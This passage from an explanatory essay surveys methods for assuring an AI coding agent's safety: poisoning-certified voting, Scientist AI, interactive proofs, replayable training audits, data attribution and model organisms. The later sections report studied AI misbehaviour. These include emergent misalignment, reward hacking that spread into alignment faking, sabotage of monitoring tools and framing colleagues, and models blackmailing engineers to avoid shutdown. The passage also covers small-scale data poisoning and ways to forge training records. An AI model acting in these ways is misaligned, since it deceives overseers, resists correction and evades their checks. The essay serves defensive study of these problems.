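| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

On the digits, thousands of poor models make a good committee. On the photographs, a committee of a thousand models gets fewer than half of the images right, so the last column has no value for it, and votes of 700 to 200 are presumably rare. The guarantee can be at most half the number of models, so adding models raises this limit, but it also makes each model less accurate and the votes closer.

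The loss is much smaller if the company trusts most of the data. When the attacker can change only the labels on the photographs, all the models can share what they learn from the unlabelled images. In this setting, Levine and Feizi get 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 models, and the guarantee covers 392 changed labels. A company that trusted its base model could do something similar by fine-tuning 1,000 copies on 100 coding examples each. But the vote would not protect against anything the base model had learned from poisoned web pages, because every copy would inherit it.

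Running 1,000 agents on every task would also be expensive, and they would rarely write identical code, so there would be no majority. Voting works better for narrow questions, such as whether to allow a command that deletes files.

Better voting schemes can strengthen the guarantees somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) does this by reusing each record in several models in a controlled way. There may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures, roughly, that if an accurate answer takes at least n clean examples, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. For example, if a coding skill takes 1,000 examples to learn, a dataset of 100,000 could tolerate about 100 poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient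 learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

Privacy and voting both guard against tampering with the training data. Neither would have helped with the model that learned to answer every question as Alice, because nobody had tampered with its data.

### Training without a stake in the consequences

Another design choice is what training rewards. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) worry that a model will acquire goals of its own if training rewards it for the effects of its outputs. They propose a system called Scientist AI, built around a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. The predictor's ideal output is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a broad prior and a fixed dataset.

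Training is consequence-invariant if it never favours one predictor over another because of what would happen after its answers were released. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also rules out choosing among checkpoints by how well their forecasts did after deployment. Developers might not think of this selection as a reward, but a predictor can improve its record by influencing events to match its forecasts. The predictor may still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. The developer can also add later observations of what happened to the dataset for a new training run.

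The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses a symmetry. Possible futures that share the same past can be swapped in any way that preserves their prior probabilities, with every question about the future relabelled to match. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such swap, the relabelled predictors are just as likely to follow one another during training as the originals were. A reward for making event A happen instead of an equally likely event B would break the symmetry, because after swapping A and B the same reward would favour a different predictor.

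In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects the direction. If a predictor treats up and down symmetrically, then whenever it pulls the number towards +5 from one position, it pulls equally hard towards −5 from the mirrored position. It therefore can't steer the number to +5 from every starting point. But it could steer the number to 0, because mirroring leaves 0 unchanged. The protection only covers outcomes that a symmetry swaps with other outcomes.

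The ideal posterior has this symmetry, but a network with random starting weights almost certainly doesn't. Even training that treats mirror-image predictors equally can preserve some of the initial asymmetry, so the safety argument needs a premise about initialisation as well as a rule about rewards.

Bengio and colleagues also assume a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the predictor itself estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it, even with this guardrail, would raise the odds of the harm beyond a chosen limit. They consider harms that require many coordinated mistakes, such as a long series of risky answers that the predictor wrongly rates as safe.

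The next step is to group all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band at initialisation, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction of any band. Adding up the bands shows that training yields a dangerous predictor with probability at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million.

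Comparing predictors within a band is sensible because it addresses whether training favours dangerous predictors over equally accurate safe ones. Rarity at initialisation proves little by itself, since training constantly finds accurate predictors that random initialisation would almost never produce. Consequence-invariance removes one obvious reason for training to favour dangerous predictors, but it doesn't prove that C is small, because danger might correlate with something training does respond to, such as gradient size.

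The premise about initialisation, that R is tiny, rests on an argument about coordination. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose replies must pass the guardrail. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors in a band made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues give this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

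That number depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence, however. A neural network uses the same weights for every question, so one flaw can cause thousands of mistakes. The guardrail in the formal definition compares the predicted odds of harm with and without releasing an answer. A predictor that always gave the same odds for both would never trigger it, and if the chatbot were harmful, that one flaw could let through all 10,000 replies. Such a predictor might be easy to find among untrained networks, and R is the worst fraction in any band, including the inaccurate ones. Bengio and colleagues recognise the general problem that the sparsity estimate can collapse if harmful errors line up with changes to the predictor that barely affect the loss.

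Neither R nor C can be calculated in practice. Researchers could refute the premise by finding many dangerous predictors within a band, but a search that found none wouldn't prove it. Bengio and colleagues offer a fallback argument that doesn't depend on either number. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior, and the system is then safe if the ideal posterior would be safe behind the same guardrail. This argument depends on the predictor being accurate, so it gives no assurance about the imperfect predictor that a company would deploy.

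Even the full argument relies on the ideal posterior's estimate of danger, which can be wrong about a hazard that the dataset doesn't reveal. The argument also doesn't cover misuse or ordinary, uncoordinated errors. The design can't simply replace current practice, because the predictor can't start from an existing language model. Rewarding the coding agent for completing real tasks would violate the rule about consequences, but the agent could still propose commands for such a predictor to approve or block.

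### Proofs that a learned result is good

An overseer who can't defend a premise about training may prefer a check that works no matter who or what produced the result. Complexity theorists have studied such checks, called interactive proofs, since the 1980s. A powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim, and a much weaker verifier asks questions before accepting or rejecting it. A good protocol is complete, meaning an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and sound, meaning no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

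Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff brought this idea to machine learning in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021). *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) explains that, in their setting, an untrusted learner collects the data and trains the model, and a verifier checks the result without repeating that work. The verifier checks that the model is probably approximately correct, meaning that with high probability its error is close to the lowest that any model in a given class could achieve. Unlike a check that a recorded training run took place, the protocol doesn't depend on how the learner found the model.

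The verifier can easily check part of this claim by estimating the model's error from random examples, as in the tests of the frozen agent. It needs the prover's help to establish that no other model in the class would do much better. The error estimate is enough for the coding agent's absolute limit of 1 harmful task in 10,000. The comparison with other models would matter for an argument like Christiano's, which compares the deployed model with the best one that training could have found.

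The known protocols are far from covering a language model. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* constructs them for certain classes of Boolean functions, which map strings of zeros and ones to a single bit. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that Mutreja and Shafer have extended the approach to more general statistical algorithms. In both cases the verifier checks average error, so a model could pass and still be wrong about the one obscure database.

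### Models that prove each answer

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each answer instead of the model. A self-proving model gives an answer and must then prove to a fixed verification program that the answer is right. Soundness holds for every question and every possible model, including one with unlimited computing power and access to the verifier's code. A model that behaves well only when watched gains nothing by doing so, because the verifier checks every answer.

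Their experiment used a small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 12 and 18, the answer is 6. The proof is two whole numbers, here −1 and 1, such that −1 × 12 + 1 × 18 = 6. The verifier checks that this sum is correct and that 6 divides both 12 and 18. Any number that divides both must also divide the sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The verifier therefore can't accept a wrong answer, however the model produced it.

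Ordinary training produced a model that was right 99.8% of the time but gave no proofs. A model trained on examples of valid proofs was right 98.8% of the time and proved 60.3% of its answers. Reinforcement learning, with the verifier supplying the reward, raised the share of answers proved to 78.3%. Including intermediate steps of the calculation in the training examples produced the highest share proved, 96.0%, with 98.6% of answers correct.

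The remaining 4% are mostly correct answers that lack a valid proof, and the verifier rejects them along with the wrong ones. Poor training therefore reduces the model's usefulness rather than its safety. A coding agent with the same rejection rate would leave 40,000 of its million tasks for someone else to handle. To limit accepted errors, the overseer would need to estimate only the verifier's failure rate, not the agent's.

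Some verifiers use random checks and can make mistakes. If a verifier accepts a bad answer with probability at most s, and the agent may try ten times on each task, the chance of accepting a bad answer on that task is at most 10s. Meeting the coding agent's limit would then require s to be at most 1 in 100,000. The value of s is a property of the verifier, which is a short program that people can analyse, and repeating the random checks usually makes s smaller.

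The guarantee requires the verifier to be a program that carries out every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies the case where the verifier is a person, who can overlook a step or misjudge an answer, so the classical theorems no longer apply directly. Replacing the person with a trained network, as in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, brings back the original problem, because the overseer then has to establish that this network can be trusted.

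### Lean proofs and the limits of specification

Mathematicians already rely on this kind of check at scale. People and AI systems can write proofs in the programming language Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. Amit and colleagues treat models that write Lean proofs as a special case of self-proving models. In 2026 AI systems produced Lean-checked proofs of new mathematical results, which people could accept without understanding how the models were trained or trusting them.

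The kernel checks the proof, but a person still has to read the theorem to make sure it is the one they wanted. Mathematicians might ask an AI system whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, wanting a theorem about a fluid with no outside force. The system might instead return a theorem about a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force. The kernel can confirm a proof of either theorem.

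For software, the theorem is a specification of what the program should do, and it is easy to leave out a requirement even for a task as simple as sorting. Suppose the company asks the coding agent for a sorting program and requires a proof that the output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so the company must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

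"Never delete a customer's data" is much harder to specify. The agent should delete data when a customer asks the company to, and it could destroy data without deleting the record by overwriting it with blanks. Someone would have to define which data belong to whom, which requests count as permission, and which changes count as destruction, and then describe the company's systems accurately. If that description were wrong, the agent could produce a flawless proof that didn't apply to the real systems. Amit and colleagues' method also needs a separate hand-written verifier for each ability.

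Bengio and colleagues face the same difficulty, since people have to specify the harmful event whose probability their guardrail estimates. They say a specification that could withstand heavy optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their predictor can at least account for several readings of an ambiguous description and err on the side of caution, whereas Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement as written.

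Partial specifications are still useful. A rule that the agent's code may write only to one directory is easy to state and prevents many kinds of damage without mentioning customers. If such checks reliably ruled out harm on 900,000 of the million tasks, the remaining 100,000 could contain all 100 harmful actions that the limit allows. The overseer would then need to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 on those tasks, which takes about 3,000 clean tests instead of 30,000.

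## Replaying a training run and computing its counterfactuals

A proof checker uses no information about how the agent learned to write code, but an overseer with a complete record of the agent's training can recompute the run. This can show whether the company trained the agent as it describes. With some extra mathematics, the overseer can also predict how the agent would have turned out without some of its training examples.

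### Checking a recorded run

Each training step uses a small batch of examples to update the weights. The result depends only on the batch, the settings, the current weights and a few other stored values, such as the state of the random number generator. If the company saves all of this regularly, an auditor can load one checkpoint, rerun the steps that followed, and check whether they produce the next checkpoint.

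Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this idea into a protocol, partly so that developers could prove they had trained a model rather than stolen it. The developer logs the weights at regular intervals, the examples in each batch, a signature of those examples, and the settings. For each pass through the data, the auditor replays the segments with the largest weight changes. A segment passes if the recomputed weights are within a set distance of the logged ones.

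The auditor also has to check the starting weights. Otherwise, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a random initialization. Jia and colleagues use a statistical test to check that the starting weights look random. A fine-tuned model like the coding agent starts from an existing model, so the existing model needs its own training record.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applied the same idea to checking that large training runs follow agreed rules. It also raised the practical problem that developers probably won't want to show anyone their data, weights and settings.

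The weak point of the 2021 protocol is the set distance it allows between recorded and recomputed weights. Honest replays on different hardware rarely produce identical weights, so the auditor can't require an exact match. But every replayed segment starts from a recorded checkpoint, so a dishonest company could shift the weights by slightly less than the allowed distance in every segment, and a thousand small shifts in the same direction could change the model a lot. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites several papers showing that people can forge records under this kind of rule. Longer segments also need a larger allowed distance. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the difference between recorded and recomputed weights grew with the number of steps replayed.

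An auditor who could require every bit to match wouldn't need an allowance at all.

### Why honest replays differ

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. But adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the format can't represent, so the computer rounds it to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

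AI companies train models on GPUs, chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. Different GPUs split up and combine long sums in different ways. Badash and colleagues gave two NVIDIA GPUs the same short calculation, whose exact answer is 0.002. One returned 0.0020 and the other returned 0. Over many training steps, small differences like this can produce noticeably different models, even with the same data and random seed.

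The simplest remedy is to replay on the same type of chip with the same software, set to do everything in a fixed order. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) did this for 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched exactly. Recording a run this way slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, with the largest slowdown on the longest texts.

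Srivastava and colleagues' method lets the auditor use a different type of chip from the trainer's. The trainer calculates in 64-bit numbers and rounds the intermediate results to 32 bits, which removes most of the discrepancies between chips. A few results are so close to the boundary between two 32-bit numbers that one chip rounds up and another rounds down. For results near a boundary, the trainer logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. With this log, three types of GPU produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million.

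Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the log for GPT-2 used about 20 megabytes per step, although the auditor needed only about 20 of its entries. A dishonest trainer could choose which roundings to log, but this would only let it select among models that the agreed data and settings might have produced, so it couldn't plant a backdoor of its choice.

Another remedy is to make every type of chip do the same arithmetic in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that does this, with about 60% overhead when training a language model with a billion parameters. Other differences between chips also need fixing. Some chips round once when they calculate a × b + c and others round twice, some treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, and different makes produce different random numbers from the same seed.

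Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, fix all of these by imposing one convention everywhere. For example, their random number generator calculates the number at position i directly from the seed and i, so the number doesn't depend on which chip does the work or how the work is divided. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 GPUs for about a month. Anyone can replay any of its 80,957 training steps on a single machine, including an Apple computer, and get exactly the same result. However, training was about five times slower than with well-optimised standard software.

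Badash and colleagues avoid slowing down training. They worked out by experiment how NVIDIA's chips add and round inside a matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, and wrote a program that imitates this on an ordinary processor. The program reproduced products of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices exactly. The auditor only needs to know which GPU the company used. But a full replay would also have to reproduce every other operation, and an ordinary processor would take far longer than a GPU.

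### Choosing which segments to replay

Replaying a whole run takes about as much compute as training, so an auditor will usually replay only a sample of its segments. The company has to commit to its records before the auditor picks the sample, because if it knew the sample in advance, it could run only those segments honestly. It can commit by handing over a hash of the records, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits them.

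Suppose the company divides the coding agent's training into 1,000 segments of 100 examples each and alters 10 of them. An auditor who replays 300 segments at random has a 70% chance of missing any particular altered segment. The chance of missing all ten is about 0.7^10, or 3%, so the auditor catches at least one about 97% of the time. If the company altered only one segment, the auditor would catch it 30% of the time and would need to replay 950 segments to have a 95% chance.

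This is a problem because a small alteration can do a lot of damage. Poisoning a language model can take only 250 documents, which would fit into three segments. The auditor would have a 66% chance of replaying at least one of those segments.

An altered segment also doesn't make later segments fail the auditor's check. They start from the altered weights, but the company trains correctly from there, so the auditor's results match the records. The auditor has to replay the altered segment to detect the change.

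Xia and colleagues try to improve the odds of catching an altered step by checking unusual steps more often. They rank steps by how much the reported loss and the weights changed, and take most of the sample from the top 15%. In 200-step runs with five altered steps, this group contained three of the five when the trainer had quadrupled the learning rate, which makes the weights move further than they should. When the trainer had skipped updates instead, the group contained none of the five in two runs and one in the third.

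They then chose sample sizes that gave at least a 90% chance of sampling an altered step, and timed the audits on a 100-step run. Compared with purely random sampling, the ranking cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% for skipped updates. Choosing these sample sizes required knowing where the alterations were, which a real auditor wouldn't. A company that knew the ranking rule could also try to make its alterations look ordinary.

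Checking even a few steps can take a lot of work, because the auditor has to replay the training from the last checkpoint saved before each one. In one test, Xia and colleagues planted two false reports and a skipped update in a 100-step run, and the auditor picked ten steps at random. The eighth step checked had a reported weight change of zero, but the recomputed change was about 0.085, so the auditor rejected the run. Checking those eight steps required replaying 34 and took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training itself.

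If a single altered segment would be unacceptable, the whole run has to be checked. Donaghy and colleagues want to divide the work among many volunteers, each of whom checks a few steps.

Arun and colleagues instead have the client pay two companies to do the same training. If the final weights differ, a referee compares hashes of the two companies' checkpoints to find the first interval in which they diverge. The companies rerun that interval, saving checkpoints more often, and the referee repeats the comparison until it finds the first step where they diverge. It then narrows the disagreement to a single operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication, and recomputes only that operation to see which company was wrong. If each round uses 20 checkpoints, the companies rerun less than 6% of the training. The client gets the right model as long as at least one company is honest,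 but has to pay for the training twice.

A replay by a second company still takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof that the training took place. Such a proof would need neither the replay nor the second company, but Arun and colleagues estimate that generating it takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

### Provenance and behaviour

A perfect replay of all 1,000 segments proves which training run produced the agent, but not how the agent will behave. If the training examples taught it to leave passwords in public files, every checkpoint will still match. Xia and colleagues say that a successful audit doesn't establish the quality of the final model, and the attacks they try to catch don't include harmful data that the company has openly recorded.

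Knowing the agent's origin still helps an overseer. It rules out secret training data, and it can confirm the premises of some bounds, such as whether the company added the noise that differential privacy requires. Donaghy and colleagues similarly point out that an audit lets people know exactly which data could have caused a model's biases, though it doesn't remove them.

### Predicting the effect of removing data

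To find out how a training example affected the agent, the company could repeat the run without that example. Doing this for every example would take 100,000 runs, and doing it for every possible group of examples would take vastly more. Predictive data attribution tries to predict the results without retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, does this very accurately when the change to the data is small.

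MAGIC gives each training example an importance, wᵢ, which multiplies that example's contribution to the training loss. An importance of 1 means that the example counts as usual, and 0 means that it is missing. The importances of all the examples form a vector w. The function f(w) is a measurement of the model that training with those importances would produce, such as its loss on one test question. The real run gives f(**1**), where every importance is 1. MAGIC approximates f near this point with a straight line in each direction, which mathematicians call a first-order expansion:

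f(w) ≈ f(**1**) + Σ (∂f/∂wᵢ)(wᵢ − 1)

The influence of example i is the derivative ∂f/∂wᵢ at w = **1**, which is how fast the measurement changes as the example's importance changes. Removing an example takes its importance from 1 to 0, so the predicted change in the measurement is minus its influence. For a group of examples, the predicted change is minus the sum of their influences.

Suppose "training" just means taking the average of 100 numbers, whose mean is 5 and one of which is 25. If each number xᵢ has importance wᵢ, the average is Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ, and the influence of the 25 is (25 − 5)/100, or 0.2. The predicted change from deleting it is therefore −0.200. The mean of the other 99 numbers is 475/99, or about 4.798, so the true change is about −0.202.

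The approximation gets worse for large changes. Suppose 20 of the 100 numbers are 25 and the other 80 average 0, so the mean is still 5. Deleting all 20 lowers the mean by 5, but the formula gives a drop of 4.

### Differentiating through training

Unlike the simple formula for an average, a neural network's f(w) involves every step of its training, so the derivative has to go back through all of those steps. Ilyas and Engstrom call the result a metagradient, which is the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training.

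A toy model is a single number that starts at 0. Each training step moves it halfway towards one example. The first example is 4, so the number moves to 2. The second is 10, so it moves to 6. An example's importance multiplies the size of its move.

The calculation starts from the last step. The second move was 4 units long, so the second example's influence on the final number is 4. The first move was 2 units long, but the second step halves any earlier difference, so the first example's influence is 1. The formula correctly predicts a final number of 5 without the first example and 2 without the second. It fails when both are removed, because it adds their separate influences and doesn't account for how the examples interact. It predicts 6 − 1 − 4 = 1, but the number would have stayed at 0.

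For a real network, MAGIC first calculates how the measurement depends on the final weights. It then goes back through training one step at a time, calculating how the examples in each step's batch affected the measurement through that step, and how the measurement depends on the training state before that step. This requires the states of the run in reverse order. Storing all of them would take too much memory, so the algorithm stores a few and recomputes the others by replaying parts of the run.

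The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning a small change in the importances changes the influences only slightly. Doubling a small change in one example's importance should roughly double its effect. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, many standard training recipes aren't smooth, because tiny changes in the data can affect the result erratically.

The developer can often find a similar recipe that is smooth, but this can take work. A simpler option is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. MAGIC then can't measure the influence of examples used in those steps. Either way, the company may have to plan for MAGIC before it trains the agent.

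### Predicting one model or the average model

Random choices in training limit how accurate any prediction can be. Ilyas and Engstrom divide the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

expected squared error = (prediction − average result)² + variance of the results

The average and the variance are taken over repeated runs with different random choices. The first part is the reducible error, which a better prediction method could reduce to zero. The variance is the irreducible error, which is the same for every method.

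Suppose a recipe is equally likely to produce an agent that does harm on 0 tasks in 10,000 or one that does harm on 2. A prediction of 3 has an expected squared error of 5, of which 4 is reducible and 1 is irreducible. The best prediction, 1, still has an expected squared error of 1 because the training data don't determine which agent the company will get.

MAGIC has no irreducible error because it holds the random choices fixed and predicts how this particular agent would have changed with different data. An overseer who wants to know about the training recipe in general can average the results over several random seeds. Hardware can introduce differences even when the seed is fixed, so the tools that make replay exact are useful here too.

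### How accurate the predictions are

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing a random 1% of the training examples, retraining the model, and comparing its actual loss on test questions with the loss MAGIC predicted. They repeated this for many random subsets and calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, which is 1 if the predictions order the retrained models correctly and about 0 if they are no better than guessing. For an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predicted losses were also close to the actual losses.

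As in the example with the 20 large numbers, accuracy falls when more data are missing. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 after removing 1% of the images and 0.78 after removing 5%. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, the correlation was above 0.99 at both levels, so the size of the drop depends on the model and data.

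Predicting the effect of removing random examples is easier than answering an overseer's usual question, such as how the agent would behave if it had trained without any of the examples that leave a password in a public file. Those examples probably all push the agent in the same direction, whereas the effects of a random 1% partly cancel out. Removing them could change the agent a lot even if they made up less than 1% of the data, and the published correlations don't show how well MAGIC would predict that change. The company could check an important prediction by retraining once without the suspect examples.

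The measurement also has to change smoothly with the model's weights. Whether the agent deletes a customer's data is a yes-or-no outcome, so the overseer would need a substitute, such as the probability that the agent assigns to the deletion command. Someone also has to think of the measurement, because MAGIC doesn't search for failures that nobody has thought of. It can help explain why the agent leaks passwords once somebody suspects that it does.

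### The cost of each question

Each measurement needs its own pass back through training, which takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training the model. For one test image on CIFAR-10, this took 15 minutes on a single GPU, and two leading earlier methods took 20 to 100 times as long as training. Those methods use roughly the same compute however many questions are asked, while MAGIC's compute grows in proportion to the number of questions. Answering 500 questions about the coding agent would take as much compute as training it 1,500 to 2,500 times.

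One pass can measure any weighted combination of questions, so Chen and colleagues reduce this computation by running a small number of passes on carefully chosen combinations and estimating the influences for each question from the results. Each pass also needs an extra calculation that runs forward through training. The table shows the rank correlations for 500 questions after removing a random 1% of the training data.

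| Passes back through training | Image classifier | Small language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Using 50 backward passes instead of 500 reduces the correlation by more than half. This is still better than using the 50 passes on 50 of the questions and estimating the rest from those results, which gives a correlation of 0.22 for the image classifier.

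The best choice of combinations depends on what the overseer wants to know. A second version of the method aims to recover the influences themselves. With 100 passes on the image classifier, its overall error was 16%, but its correlation was only 0.34. The two measures differ because a few questions with very large influences largely determine the overall error, while the correlation weights every question equally.

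An overseer who wants to explain one or two specific incidents should probably spend the compute on the exact calculation. It may also be practical for questions about the agent's work as a whole. For example, the average probability of a harmful command over 10,000 test tasks is a single measurement, so finding which training examples raised it takes only one pass.

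## Model organisms as stand-ins for the model to be judged

Replay and MAGIC both start from the coding agent's own training run. A company can also train a different model as a stand-in, using a similar recipe, and infer that the agent will behave in much the same way. The stand-in is often smaller or older than the agent, so it costs less. Researchers deliberately train some stand-ins to fail. These are called model organisms, after the flies and mice that biologists study to learn about other animals.

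How closely the stand-in has to resemble the agent depends on what the company wants to know. One model that fails is enough to show that a kind of training can cause the failure, but it may be nearly useless for estimating the failure's frequency or the chance of catching it. Estimating how often a recipe causes the failure takes many runs of that recipe. Testing whether an auditor's tools would catch the failure takes models with failures that the researchers already know about and that are about as hard to find as the one the company fears.

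### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This broad misbehaviour after narrow training is called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect and looked for it in other settings.

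They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each question came with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each kind of answer, with three random seeds per dataset, and asked the resulting models 44 test questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Training on any of the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a reviewer would more easily miss them.

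Wang and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, with an automated grader that rewarded wrong answers. Misalignment appeared in many of the subject areas tested, although the model received only scores and no bad answers to copy.

This is about the best evidence an overseer could ask for that the failure can arise. The correct-answer datasets show that fine-tuning alone doesn't cause it. The company now has a reason to test its coding agent on questions unrelated to coding, even if every flaw in the 100,000 examples is a coding flaw.

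The frequency of misalignment, however, varies a lot with the model and the training recipe. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, separately on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Half of each dataset was ordinary chat. Of the six resulting models, only Qwen3-8B trained on the financial advice became significantly misaligned, in 18% of its answers (±8 points). The other five showed almost no misalignment, which the paper attributes to the ordinary chat. A company that had used Gemma as its stand-in, with the same mixture, would have concluded that there was no problem.

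The length of training also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) worked mostly with 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and found that misalignment usually grew as the loss on the narrow data fell. None of the learning-rate schedules they tried produced a model that learned the bad advice equally well but stayed much better aligned elsewhere. A stand-in whose training stops early will therefore probably show less misalignment than the model it stands in for.

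They also trained on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and so did the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. Wang and colleagues had found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one was slightly incoherent. The two results come from different models and data, and it isn't clear which a company should apply to its own model.

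There is some reason to expect the effect itself to carry over between models. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o has a "toxic persona" feature, a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to a malicious character. The feature was active in every misaligned model they examined. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Turning up a single feature made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers, and turning features down brought misaligned models close to normal. A shared mechanism supports the inference better than shared behaviour alone, but the company still can't tell from it how strongly its own dataset would activate those features.

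### Misalignment that grows out of cheating

Betley's model learned from data that someone had deliberately made bad. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and elsewhere published a study with a more ordinary starting point, reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it earns the reward without doing the task, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments.

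The model learned to cheat all the time. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* reports that it also pretended to be aligned, disrupted monitoring and framed colleagues, although nobody had trained it to do any of this. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback, the standard remedy, made it behave well in conversation but not in programming work, so an overseer who tested it only by chatting with it would have approved it.

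The researchers in the study also changed the instructions that the model saw during training. When the instructions strictly forbade cheating, the model cheated anyway and became more misaligned. When they permitted cheating, the model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour dropped dramatically. The proposed explanation is that a model with permission doesn't learn to connect cheating with being bad. Because a few sentences of instructions changed the outcome, a stand-in trained with different instructions could mislead the company even if it matched the real recipe in everything else.

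For example, when Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied reward hacking on real coding tasks, they found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. The coding agent's developer will not use either laboratory's training procedure.

The Anthropic study also can't show how often a model learns to cheat unaided in a normal training run, because the researchers gave the model its first cheats. The company would need to know that frequency. *Countdown-Code* suggests that a small share of cheating examples is enough. In its experiments, open-weight models learned to cheat when 1% of their fine-tuning examples contained cheating, and later reinforcement learning amplified the habit and spread it beyond the original task. In the coding agent's dataset, 1% is 1,000 examples, and that many could get in by accident if another AI model wrote the dataset and sometimes cheated.

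### Comparing recipes on older models

Stand-ins are probably most useful for choosing between recipes, since a comparison can carry over to a new model even if the exact rates don't. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used two older Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, this way in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to stop a failure Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models, which in fictional scenarios might blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage a competitor's research, or frame someone for a crime. Both older models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published these scenarios, so their pretraining data could not have described the test.

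Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI resists the temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then rewrote the responses so that the AI also reasoned about its values, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, the rate fell to about 1%.

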